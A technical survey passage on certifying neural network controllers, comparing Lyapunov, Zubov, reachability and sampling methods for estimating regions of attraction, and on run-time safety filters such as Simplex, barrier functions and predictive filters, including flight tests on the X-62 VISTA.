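The regions are measured by volume in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. The region for the quadrotor with lidar is 164 times as large as before, but volume exaggerates progress when there are many state variables. Stretching a region by a factor of 1.9 in each of eight directions is enough to multiply its volume by 164. The region for the six-variable quadrotor is about 16 times as large, which is equivalent to stretching it by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction.

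The certified share of the box B also falls steeply with the number of variables. It is 88 per cent for the pendulum, 1 per cent for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1 per cent for the quadrotor with lidar.

Training on boxes was faster for the two systems with two state variables and slower for the three larger ones. For the quadrotor with lidar, training took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total time, including verification, fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours. For the six-variable quadrotor, the total time rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours, but the region was larger.

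Reusing the training boxes accounts for most of the speed of the final proof on the largest system. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Training started with about 44,000 boxes and ended with 20 million, of which 94 per cent needed no more splitting. The verifier still examined 2.7 billion boxes to settle the rest.

### Searching for larger regions with exact solvers

In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) use mixed-integer programming to find the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions and to enlarge the region of attraction. They build the Lyapunov function V from piecewise linear functions that rise in every direction away from the target, so V has no local minimum except at the target and its sublevel sets are nested.

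The method measures the region V(x) ≤ r by the largest cube around the target that fits inside it. The solver finds the smallest number l such that V(x) is at most l times the largest absolute coordinate of x throughout the region, so the cube extends r/l in each direction. The method then adjusts the weights to reduce l, choosing a direction that does not increase the worst violation of the Lyapunov condition, and retrains whenever the enlarged region fails that condition.

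With the region fixed, the paper's Lyapunov function V cut training time by 24 per cent for a cart-pole and 89 per cent for a vehicle following a circle, compared with an ordinary ReLU network. Searching for a larger region took longer, up to 250 minutes for a pendulum, but visibly enlarged the regions of all four test systems, which had two to four state variables.

Wang and colleagues needed piecewise linear dynamics for the solver, so they trained another network to approximate each system. The certificate applies to this approximation and does not extend to the original equations without a bound on the approximation error. In simulations of the original equations, the sampled trajectories converged.

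Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid this problem by enclosing the true equations between linear bounds on each cell. They first prove the condition on a training box, then add rings of states one at a time, without retraining, until a ring fails the check. On the pendulum, with their best type of V, the certified area averaged 132 within the training box and 821 after they added rings. The controller has 177 weights and V has 342, and a full run took just over four minutes.

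Shi and colleagues certified 505 inside the same training box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still use the older condition, which probably explains part of the difference. They require V to decrease throughout the box and their sublevel set to stay clear of the box's sides.

In this method, the Lyapunov function V is half the squared length of a network's output, and limits built into the network control how elongated the sublevel sets can be. Rounder sets generally gave larger certified regions. On the pendulum, a limit that forced the sets to be nearly round gave an area of 1,511, compared with 232 for a loose limit. A more flexible V does not always certify a larger region. For the car following a path, a plain quadratic function certified an area of 56 after rings were added, more than twice as much as the network.

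### The largest regions so far

Li and colleagues argue that choosing the training box in advance limits the size of the region more than the networks do. They expand the box to include every state that converging trajectories pass through. They also use Zubov's equation, which describes the region's edge exactly, to choose training states on both sides of the estimated edge. In six dimensions, random sampling would almost never produce a state inside the region.

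For the cart-pole, this gave a region with a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for Shi and colleagues' method. The box that Shi and colleagues used for this system has a volume of 16, so their method could not have come close to 306 however well it trained. Li and colleagues' method succeeded in all five training runs on every system. The methods of Yang and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues succeeded in 40 to 100 per cent of runs on the systems with two state variables, and Shi and colleagues' method succeeded in only one of five runs on the cart-pole.

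These figures depend on how the comparison is run. Yang and colleagues' released pendulum controller has a region of 239, but Li and colleagues obtained an average of 71 when they repeated the training.

The strength of the evidence falls as the number of state variables rises:

| System | State variables | Region | Evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
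| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | Gradient search found no violation | – |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | More than a million simulated runs converged | – |

The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the one Shi and colleagues' method gave, or about seven times the width in each direction. Unlike theirs, it has no formal proof. For the full quadrotor, a longer gradient search still found states where V rises, so this V is not a valid certificate for the whole region.

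Li and colleagues proved a weaker property for the planar quadrotor. They checked only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, and showed that V falls everywhere in this band. A continuous-time trajectory cannot cross the band outwards, so one that starts where V is at most 0.2 stays there. Even this check took 58 hours, and it does not show that the state converges. The argument would fail in discrete time, because the state could jump over the band in a single step.

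Their proofs take longer partly because they work in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the product of V's gradient and the system's velocity. Linear bounds on products are loose. Shi and colleagues' discrete-time proof only has to compare V at two states.

### Only a model, and only a few dimensions

All these proofs apply to equations that the real machine may not obey. If the equations are wrong, the certified region can include states from which the machine fails, as the earlier examples of model error showed.

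One way to handle disturbances is to require the Lyapunov function V to decrease under every disturbance up to a given size. Wei and colleagues do this in continuous time, with a limit on the disturbance that can vary from state to state. They add the largest effect the disturbance could have on V to the condition the verifier checks. The state then ends up near the target and stays there.

In the running example, suppose an error of up to ε enters each step. With V(x) = x² and the clipped control −1.5x, the next state is at most 0.5x + ε near the target, so V is guaranteed to fall only if x is above 2ε. Near the edge, x must again be below 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the proof covers the states from 0.2 to 0.9. Excluding the neighbourhood of the target then does not weaken the guarantee, because errors can keep the state anywhere within 0.2 of the target.

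Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm. The method is sound, but it relies on a limit on the disturbance instead of on the accuracy of the equations, and that limit has to come from measurements. Real controllers never measure the whole state, so Yang and colleagues use observers to estimate it. Their proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but not for sensor noise.

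There is no comparable solution yet for the limit on dimensions. Halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes once for each state variable, as with the grids of training samples for networks that imitate a planner. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the activity of units inside the network as well as on the state, which might need fewer pieces. Yang and colleagues name camera and point cloud inputs as a future goal, but an image would add thousands of input variables to a method that has so far worked with eight.

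## Computing the largest region: Zubov's equation, reachability and sampling

A Lyapunov certificate proves that a region is safe, but it does not show how much of the envelope lies outside that region. Zubov's equation instead describes the entire region of attraction of a given controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state that the best possible controller could keep safe. Random simulation estimates what share of the states in a region lead to failure, however complicated the system is.

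### An equation that contains the edge

Many functions satisfy the Lyapunov inequality, and each gives a different region. Vladimir Zubov replaced the inequality with an equation whose solution reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction.

Choose a cost α(x) that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, such as x², and let V(x) be its sum along the closed-loop trajectory from x. The sum is infinite if the trajectory never approaches the target, and finite if it converges fast enough. Since a network cannot output infinity, the method uses W(x) = 1 − e^{−V(x)}, which rises from 0 at the target to 1 where V is infinite. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the equation for systems that move in steps:

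W(x) − W(next state) = (1 − e^{−α(x)}) (1 − W(next state)).

This is the same as 1 − W(x) = e^{−α(x)} (1 − W(next state)). Applying it n times gives

1 − W(x) = e^{−(cost of the first n steps)} (1 − W(state after n steps)).

If the trajectory converges, the last factor approaches 1, because W is continuous and zero at the target. W(x) is then below 1. If it does not converge, the cost grows without limit and the right-hand side shrinks to zero for any bounded W, so W(x) must be 1.

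For the running example with the control −1.5x clipped to the limit and α(x) = x², the values are:

| Start x | Total cost V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.93 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 0.994 |
| 0.999 | 8.38 | 0.9998 |
| 1 or more | infinite | 1 |

The designer can include limits on the state by making α infinite outside them. W is then 1 at every state whose trajectory breaks a limit, and the states with W < 1 form the envelope.

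*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) works in continuous time and gives an example with an exact solution. If x changes at the rate −x + x³, it returns to zero only from |x| < 1. With a suitable cost function, the solution is W(x) = x², which equals 1 at the edges of that region, x = ±1.

### Training a network to solve Zubov's equation

For most systems, W has no known formula, so Liu and colleagues train a *physics-informed* network, whose training loss measures how badly it violates an equation. They measure this violation at 300,000 random states. Two other terms in the loss penalise errors where the value is known in advance (0 at the target and 1 outside the region) and errors against values from simulated trajectories.

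The simulated values matter because the equation also has a useless solution. In the running example, a function that is 0 at the target and 1 everywhere else satisfies the equation at every state. This function is not continuous, but a network can approximate it with a narrow dip around the target and a small average error, and the estimated region would then be almost empty.

A trained network only approximates W, so Liu and colleagues verify the result with the solver dReal. They first prove that a small region around the target is safe, using a quadratic Lyapunov function and a bound on how far the dynamics depart from linear. This step covers the target itself, which many verifiers exclude. They then prove that W falls everywhere between two levels and that the lower level lies inside the small region. *LyZNet* (2024) describes their software, which handles both training and verification.

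They compared the verified regions with those from degree-six sum-of-squares polynomials. Each system has two state variables, and the percentages are shares of the true region of attraction.

| System | Network | Sum of squares | Highest verified level of W | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 95.6% | 94.2% | 0.898 | 16 minutes |
| The same, stiffer | 85.1% | 70.9% | 0.640 | 7 minutes |
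| Two-machine power system | 82.5% | 18.5% | 0.742 | 56 minutes |

The network's advantage is largest for the power system, whose equations contain sines that a polynomial method has to approximate. With an exact solution, every level below 1 would pass verification. The verified levels are well below 1, so the remaining errors leave a noticeable part of the region unverified.

Liu and colleagues handled a larger system, ten weakly connected oscillators with 20 state variables in all, by training one small network per oscillator and verifying the parts together, which took 13 hours. For a ten-variable system with no such division, they had to keep the network simple enough to verify, and it certified a smaller region than a quadratic function did.

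### What the best controller could save

Zubov's equation needs a fixed controller. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead asks which states some controller could keep within the limits, whatever the disturbance. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative at failed ones. The *safety value* V_k(x) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance d as badly as possible. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a recursion that is equivalent to

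V₀(x) = ℓ(x),

V_k(x) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k−1}(f(x, u, d)) ).

The calculation runs backward from the end of the horizon. It takes a minimum where the Bellman equation takes a sum, because a large margin later cannot make up for a failure. The states with V_k(x) ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, from which no controller can rule out failure within k steps.

In the running example, suppose there is no disturbance and failure means |x| ≥ 2, so ℓ(x) = 2 − |x|. For |x| between 1 and 2, full control gives V_k(x) = 1 − 2ᵏ(|x| − 1), so the edge of the tube is at 1 + 1/2ᵏ. This is 1.5 for one step, 1.25 for two and 1.0078 for seven. A start at 1.01, which looked safe for six steps in the earlier example, enters the tube at k = 7. As k grows, the edge approaches 1, the largest state that any controller can hold.

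A state can be safe without approaching the target, so Feng and colleagues also define a reach-avoid version, in which the state must enter a target set before any failure.

The traditional method stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At four bytes per point, storing V for a single time step in six dimensions takes four terabytes, and the computer has to repeat the minimisation at every point in every step. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions.

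### Replacing the grid with a network

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation. At each state and time, either the value equals the current margin, or it changes at the rate set by the best control and the worst disturbance. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network with sine activations to satisfy this equation at random points. The computation required depends on how complicated the tube is and only indirectly on the number of state variables. The paper applies the method to three vehicles avoiding one another (nine variables) and to a narrow passage (ten).

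DeepReach's training loss treats overestimates and underestimates of the value alike, although only overestimates are dangerous. In the running example with k = 3, the true edge is 1.125. A value that is 0.1 too low moves the edge in to 1.1125 and excludes some safe states, while one that is 0.1 too high moves it out to 1.1375 and labels states as safe when failure from them is unavoidable. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adapts general convergence theory to such solvers, but that theory describes the limit where the error in the equation vanishes everywhere, which training never reaches.

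*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains its network to err on the safe side, by underestimating the value. The network can never give a value above the current margin, and the loss trains the value to fall ε per unit of time faster than the equation requires. An exact solution of this modified equation is never too high, and after time τ it is at most ετ too low. In the running example, an ε of 0.02 per step would move the three-step edge from 1.125 to 1.1175. A second loss term keeps the network from declaring every state unsafe, which happened without that term.

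Givens and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft, one chasing the other. This problem has six variables but reduces to three, so the exact answer can be computed on a grid. DeepReach labelled 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.06 per cent. They also shifted the threshold of every network, including ConDR, to meet the same limit on missed unsafe states (5, 3 or 1 per cent). At each limit, the DeepReach and ConDR tubes were almost the same size. This suggests that much of ConDR's gain in classification on this problem comes from a better-placed threshold.

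A well-classified region does not guarantee a good controller. Givens and colleagues let each network override a simple controller whenever the network's value reached zero, and started the aircraft only from states that the grid had shown to be safe. Against a learned pursuer, 9.8 per cent of runs with DeepReach and 7.8 per cent with ConDR still ended in a collision. The override takes its control from the slope of V, and a network can get the slope wrong even where it gets the sign right. In larger problems, where no exact answer exists, ConDR reduced collisions from 12.6 to 4.2 per cent with nine variables and from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent with 13, although a collision may have been unavoidable from some of the starting states.

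Other recent solvers avoid training on the slope of V. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides time into slices and trains one network per slice, starting at the end of the horizon. Within a slice, the target value at x is the smaller of ℓ(x) and a weighted average, which combines the value at x in the later slice with the best value reachable by a short move in the current one. Because the current slice has a weight below 1, the equation for each slice has a single solution without the discount factor that earlier methods used to ensure this. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true value as the steps shrink, though the trained networks add error. In tests on systems with 13 and 40 variables, they found the method less sensitive to the learning rate than DeepReach-type solvers. They also warn that comparing volumes can hide errors at the boundary,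 where the controller has to act.

Feng and colleagues choose controls by comparing the learned values that result from the two extreme settings of each control input. They report accurate values on benchmarks with up to 80 state variables. In a racing task, their network used more than 16,000 sensor inputs and then kept a physical model car from colliding on a track. These results are experimental, and none is proved to hold for every state.

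Neural safety values can be formally verified. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that learns a model of the closed loop from data, trains V on that model and then verifies the result. The proof applies only to the learned model. The paper argues that the method's counterexamples are too sparse, since each one corrects V only locally, and proposes a more systematic search of the state space.

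### What a run of successes proves

Simulation can bound the share of starting states that fail, even without a value function. Suppose an engineer draws n starting states independently at random, and every run succeeds. If a share p of all starts would fail, the chance of this outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. With 95 per cent confidence, the failing share is therefore below about 3/n, or 0.1 per cent for n = 3,000. One failure in the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. It does not depend on the number of state variables, so 3,000 runs give the same bound for a pendulum and a humanoid robot.

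The same reasoning can correct a neural tube. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, compute such a correction for DeepReach and demonstrate it on a rocket landing and on vehicles avoiding one another. Suppose that, in the running example, a network wrongly labels every |x| < 1.05 as safe. The engineer draws 3,000 starting points from this region, simulates each under full control, and moves the edge in to the innermost point that fails. The new edge is typically near 1.0003. A thin unsafe strip remains, but with 95 per cent confidence it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the original region. The simulations have to be long enough, because after only seven steps, starting points as far out as 1.0078 would still look safe.

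This *scenario* method covers the worst error in the sample, whereas *conformal* methods cover a chosen share of the errors. Givens and colleagues measured how far their network violated the equation at 200,000 random points, sorted the violations and took the one at rank 198,137. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of points have a violation no larger than this. They used this bound to enlarge the tube, which then filled 7.1 per cent of the state space for the 13-variable quadrotor, compared with 12.4 per cent for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues do not call the result a formal certificate, because the theorem behind the enlargement requires the bound to hold at every point, and the remaining 1 per cent could include much of the tube's edge.

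Sampling can miss a small set of states that always fail. In the running example, suppose a network applies the clipped −1.5x, except that every state between 0.51 and 0.5101 stays where it is. These states and the starts further out that lead to them all fail, and together they make up 0.01 per cent of the states between −1 and 1. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random runs all succeed. If they do, the bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate is correct, but a start at 0.51005 fails every time. If the machine normally starts between 0.505 and 0.515, its failure rate is 1 per cent, ten times the bound, because the test starts came from a different distribution.

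The choice of distribution matters more as the number of variables grows. In a six-dimensional box, the central region that extends a tenth of the way to each face holds a millionth of the volume. A test with 3,000 uniformly sampled starting states will almost certainly include none from this region, although a working controller spends most of its time near the target.

The engineer also has to settle on the controller and the region before drawing the final sample. Retraining on the failures and then counting successes from the same starting states would invalidate the bound.

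### A verified core with a tested outer layer

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) combines all these ideas. *Transverse feedback linearisation* is a path-following method that uses a change of coordinates and a matching control law to make the deviation from the path obey a stable linear equation. The control law divides by a quantity such as the speed of a wheeled robot or the thrust of a quadrotor, so it is undefined when that quantity reaches zero.

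As long as the control law remains defined, the linear equation forces the deviation to shrink. Malik and colleagues prove that a starting state therefore belongs to the region exactly when its trajectory stays within the admissible states, where the control law is well defined and the state limits hold. This also simplifies Zubov's equation, because the total cost splits into a quadratic function, which they can calculate, and a safety value, which is the largest penalty along the trajectory for coming close to a limit. Only the safety value needs a network. The safety value at x is the larger of the highest penalty over a short stretch of trajectory from x and the safety value at the end of that stretch, so training never requires simulating a trajectory until it converges.

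The estimate has two layers. The inner layer is a sublevel set of the quadratic function, verified with interval branch and bound. The outer layer is a sublevel set of the learned function. Random states are searched for counterexamples, from which the learned function does not decrease within a few time units, and the level is lowered until the set contains none of those found. Coverage was measured against 50,000 simulated starting states per case.

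| | Robot on a circle | Robot on a sine curve | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Covered by the verified inner layer | 6.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Covered by both layers | 72.0% | 83.4% | 19.1% |
| Better of two other neural Zubov solvers | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Cells checked for the inner layer | 0.9 million | 1.0 million | 21 million |
| Time to verify the inner layer | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 hour |

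Nearly all the coverage comes from the layer without a proof. One of the two competing solvers, the method of Liu and colleagues, covered 95.6 per cent of the Van der Pol oscillator's region but at most 6.4 per cent of these regions. Malik and colleagues reimplemented both solvers. Even when they used the best level that the simulated answers would allow, the solvers covered no more than 20.2, 33.7 and 2.4 per cent.

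Many states can fail even when sampling finds few counterexamples. Suppose V(x) = |x| and the controller for the running example converges from |x| < 0.3, sends every state from 0.3 to 0.65 to exactly 0.3, and applies full control beyond 0.65. It treats negative states symmetrically. V falls everywhere except at 0, 0.3 and −0.3, so random samples would find no counterexample. Yet 70 per cent of the states between −1 and 1 end up stuck at 0.3 or −0.3.

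Malik and colleagues therefore ran a second test that simulates the starts directly. In each of the three cases they drew a million new starts, kept those inside the combined estimate of four trained networks, and followed them until they reached the inner layer. One start failed in each case. If the numerical simulation is accurate, the unsafe part of each estimate occupies at most 17 millionths of the box of states, with one chance in a million that this bound is wrong. The quadrotor's estimate fills about 14 per cent of its box, so by the same bound at most about 0.01 per cent of that estimate is unsafe. Each failure also means that at least one network's outer layer extends beyond the true region, so no verifier could have proved that layer safe.

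### Proofs, estimates and dimensions

| Method | What is proved | What is estimated | State variables reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubov network with a verifier, Liu and colleagues | Convergence from every state in a sublevel set | The rest of the region of attraction | 2 near the full region, 20 in linked pairs |
| Two layers, Malik and colleagues | Convergence from the inner layer, up to rounding in the software | The outer layer | 4 and 6 |
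| Reachability on a grid | Convergence to the true value as the grid becomes finer | The value between grid points | About 5 |
| Neural reachability | Usually nothing for the trained network | The whole tube, sometimes with a sampled bound | 13 with a sampled bound, 80 in benchmarks |
| Random simulation | A limit on the failing share, at a stated confidence | The location of the failures | Any number that a computer can simulate |

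An engineer can use methods that take less computation to diagnose the stricter ones. For the planar quadrotor, 56 per cent of the box converges in simulation, but the verified layer is almost empty, so the proof is what limits the verified region. A reachability calculation could show whether another controller would keep more of the box safe.

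## Keeping the system inside the region at run time

A region certified for one controller can also protect the system from a second, unverified controller. At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the unverified controller's proposed action would produce. If that state lies in the certified region, the action is safe to apply because the verified controller could still take over from there. Otherwise, the verified controller has to take over now.

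In the running example at x = 0.8, the next state is 1.6 + u, which is recoverable only if u is below −0.6. A proposal of −0.7 passes the check because it leads to 0.9, but −0.5 fails because it leads to 1.1, from which no control can bring the state back. The check is the same whether the proposal comes from a formula, a large network or a person.

A monitor that checks only the current state, and not the proposed control, is much weaker. Even at x = 0, a control of 1 moves the state to 1, from which it can never reach the target, so the monitor would have to leave every decision to the verified controller. If the unverified controller can output at most 0.5 in either direction, the monitor works, but it has to switch to the verified controller as soon as |x| reaches 0.25.

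### Switching to a trusted controller

The *Simplex* architecture switches between two complete controllers. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 paper by Seto and others and to Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches to the simpler one when the first one's proposed action may be unsafe. The module switches back when the system is safe and stable again. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

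One possible trusted controller for the running example is −1.5x, clipped to the limit, with a certified region of |x| ≤ 0.9. With this controller, the monitor accepts proposals up to −0.7 at x = 0.8. It rejects those between −0.7 and −0.6, although they would also keep the state recoverable. The monitor is stricter when the trusted controller is the tanh policy, whose certified region is |x| ≤ 0.77. At x = 0.7 it rejects everything above −0.63, although any control below −0.4 would keep the state recoverable.

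A small certified region therefore restricts the learned controller even where that controller is good. To address this, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several trusted controllers for a path-following robot and construct their regions at run time to suit the current context. This kept the robot safe when they injected faults. Another option is to calculate at run time, within a fixed computing budget, which states the system could reach next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this calculation as a basis for the switching decision.

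### Changing the proposal as little as possible

A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive on the states that the system may occupy and negative elsewhere. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use the form for systems that move in steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative at the next step, so the state never leaves the set. The filter applies the control closest to the proposal among the permitted controls that satisfy the inequality.

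For the running example, take h(x) = 1 − |x| and γ = 0.5. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2 and must be at least 0.1 at the next step. The next state can therefore be at most 0.9, which means the control can be at most −0.7. If the proposal is −0.3, the filter applies −0.7, whereas the trusted controller in the Simplex arrangement would apply −1. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 0.1, the control at the same state can be at most −0.78.

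The inequality is useful only if, at every state in the set, some permitted control satisfies it. Suppose the state limit is |x| ≤ 2 and the engineer sets h(x) = 2 − |x|. At x = 0.8 with γ = 0.5, the filter accepts a control of −0.2, which leads to x = 1.4. There h is 0.6 and must be at least 0.3 at the next step, but even full control leads to x = 1.8, where h is 0.2. No permitted control satisfies the inequality, and the state is already outside the recoverable set. A barrier function therefore has to come from a certified region or a reachability calculation rather than from the state limits alone.

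Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid calculating such a set in advance. Their method simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. The state counts as safe if the simulated path respects every limit and ends in a small set that the backup controller can hold indefinitely. The smallest margin along the path serves as h. The method then blends the two commands:

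control = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) when h is not negative.

λ is 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup controller has full authority, and close to zero far inside it. The blend needs neither an optimiser nor the slope of h, which is difficult to compute for an aircraft model with many state variables.

The proof that the blend keeps the system safe applies to continuous time, where the state cannot jump over the edge. In the running example, with 1 − |x| as the margin, the clamped −1.618x as the backup, and β = 10, the backup has a weight of only 0.135 at x = 0.8. If the proposal is zero, the state moves to 1.46 in one step and escapes. With β = 1, the blend keeps every recoverable state recoverable whatever the proposal, but it passes on only 63 per cent of the proposed control even at the target. A digital version needs time steps short enough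 that the state changes little during each one.

### Finding a safe plan that begins near the proposal

A *predictive safety filter* also works without a large certified region. At each step, an optimiser searches for plans of N controls that respect the limits and end in a terminal set where a trusted controller can take over. It chooses the plan whose first control is closest to the proposed one, and the filter applies that control. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger published the method for linear systems in 2018 and for nonlinear ones in 2021. Newer work, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), combines the method with learned models.

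With the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.618 and a proposal of −0.3 at x = 0.8, the running example gives:

| Planned steps | States from which a plan exists | Control that the filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.809 | −0.98 |
| 2 | up to 0.905 | −0.79 |
| 3 | up to 0.952 | −0.70 |
| 6 | up to 0.994 | −0.61 |

A longer plan lets the state get closer to the edge, so the filter changes the proposal less. If the optimiser fails at a step, the filter can fall back on the previous plan, shifted by one step, which remains valid if the model is exact.

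The filter ensures safety but not convergence, because it minimises only the distance from the proposal. If a learned controller keeps proposing zero, the three-step filter lets the state drift out to 0.905 and holds it there. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the optimisation can also be slow and has no guaranteed finishing time.

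### Checking a network's plan without an optimiser

Hose and colleagues train a network to imitate a predictive controller's whole plan instead of its first control. A computer can check a complete plan with a single simulation, which takes far less time than finding one. Their algorithm always keeps a valid plan in reserve. At each step it does the following:

1. Measure the state and obtain a plan of N controls from the network.
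2. Simulate the plan. Reject it if it breaks a limit or ends outside the terminal set.
3. If it passes, compare its cost with that of the stored plan and keep the cheaper one.
4. Apply the first control of the plan that was kept.
5. Remove that control, add one from the local controller at the end, and store the result for the next step.

In the running example with N = 2 and the usual terminal set and terminal cost, the stored plan at x = 0.8 is −1 followed by −0.6, with a cost of 3.89. If the network outputs −0.7 and then −1, the plan ends at 0.8, outside the terminal set, so the algorithm rejects it. If the network outputs −1 twice, the plan ends at 0.2, inside the terminal set, and its cost is only 3.17, so the algorithm replaces the stored plan with it.

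The state is now 0.6, and the stored plan has a cost of 1.53. Suppose the network outputs −0.8 and then −0.6. This plan is valid and safe, but its cost is higher, at 1.69, so the algorithm continues with the stored plan.

Hose and colleagues prove that the closed loop respects every limit at all times and converges to the target, assuming an exact model, the classical terminal conditions and a valid plan at the start. They make no assumption about the network's accuracy. With a useless network, the system would complete its first plan and then follow the local controller. The shifted-plan argument still applies, because the algorithm replaces the stored plan only with one that has a lower objective value.

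They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter that had to avoid a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Time per decision, network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time for one iteration of a conventional solver | 0.7 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Share of steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |
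| Share of rejections with a broken state limit | 0.2% | 72.5% |
| Share of rejections with a higher cost | 99.9% | 40.6% |

A plan can fail for several reasons at once, so the last two rows can add up to more than 100 per cent. The stored plan beat the reactor network's plan in almost half of all steps, but the network's plans were almost never dangerous. Once a good plan is stored, even a small error makes the network's new plan perform slightly worse than the stored one, as in the running example. The share of rejected plans is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe a network is. The quadcopter's network had far fewer plans rejected, but most of those would have broken a limit.

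Solving the problem completely with the conventional solver took about 10,000 times as long as running the network and the check. For the quadcopter, the solver took seconds, but the quadcopter needs a decision every tenth of a second. Hose and colleagues attribute part of the solver's slowness to the terminal constraint and to starting each solution from scratch, so a better-tuned solver would narrow the gap.

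The controller needs a valid first plan, which restricts where it can start. The network's own plan was valid from more than 99 per cent of random test states for the reactor and 72 per cent for the quadcopter. From the other states, someone has to supply a first plan, for example by solving the problem offline. Hose and colleagues tried to raise these shares by generating the training data with slightly tightened limits.

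The check's reliability also depends on the model's accuracy. If the state actually grows by a factor of 2.1, the plan that should bring 0.8 to 0.2 in two steps brings it only to 0.43. The algorithm does not test whether the stored plan is still valid after such a deviation. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work.

### In the air and on the track

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the blended filter with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The limits covered altitude, position and the g-force on the pilot, and the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. A human pilot supplied the proposals and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. Even if these had been random samples, they would only show with 95 per cent confidence that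 the failure rate was below about 19 per cent.

In the g-force test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. The filter clamped the command at the limit, which is enough to keep the modelled g-force within the limit because it never overshoots its command. The measured g-force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft differed from the model, and the theorem does not cover that difference.

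The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has a much longer record. It uses navigation and terrain data to predict a crash, takes control at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12. Both pages are undated, so one count may simply be older. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the system was still expanding that year. The figures show that switching to a backup saves lives, but they do not include a rate of missed or needless interventions.

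*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tests, on a real car, a safety filter that uses a learned barrier function. A driver tried to race around an oval track while the filter corrected the driver's commands. Near the edge of the track, the filter changed the steering command by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees). It also slowed the car before a turn, which a filter that reacted only at the edge could not have done.

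### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out how to build such an arrangement, which it calls *run-time assurance*, for unmanned aircraft. The unverified part is the "complex function", which can be a neural network or a pilot, as in the standard's ground-collision example. The designer surrounds it with an input manager that validates sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

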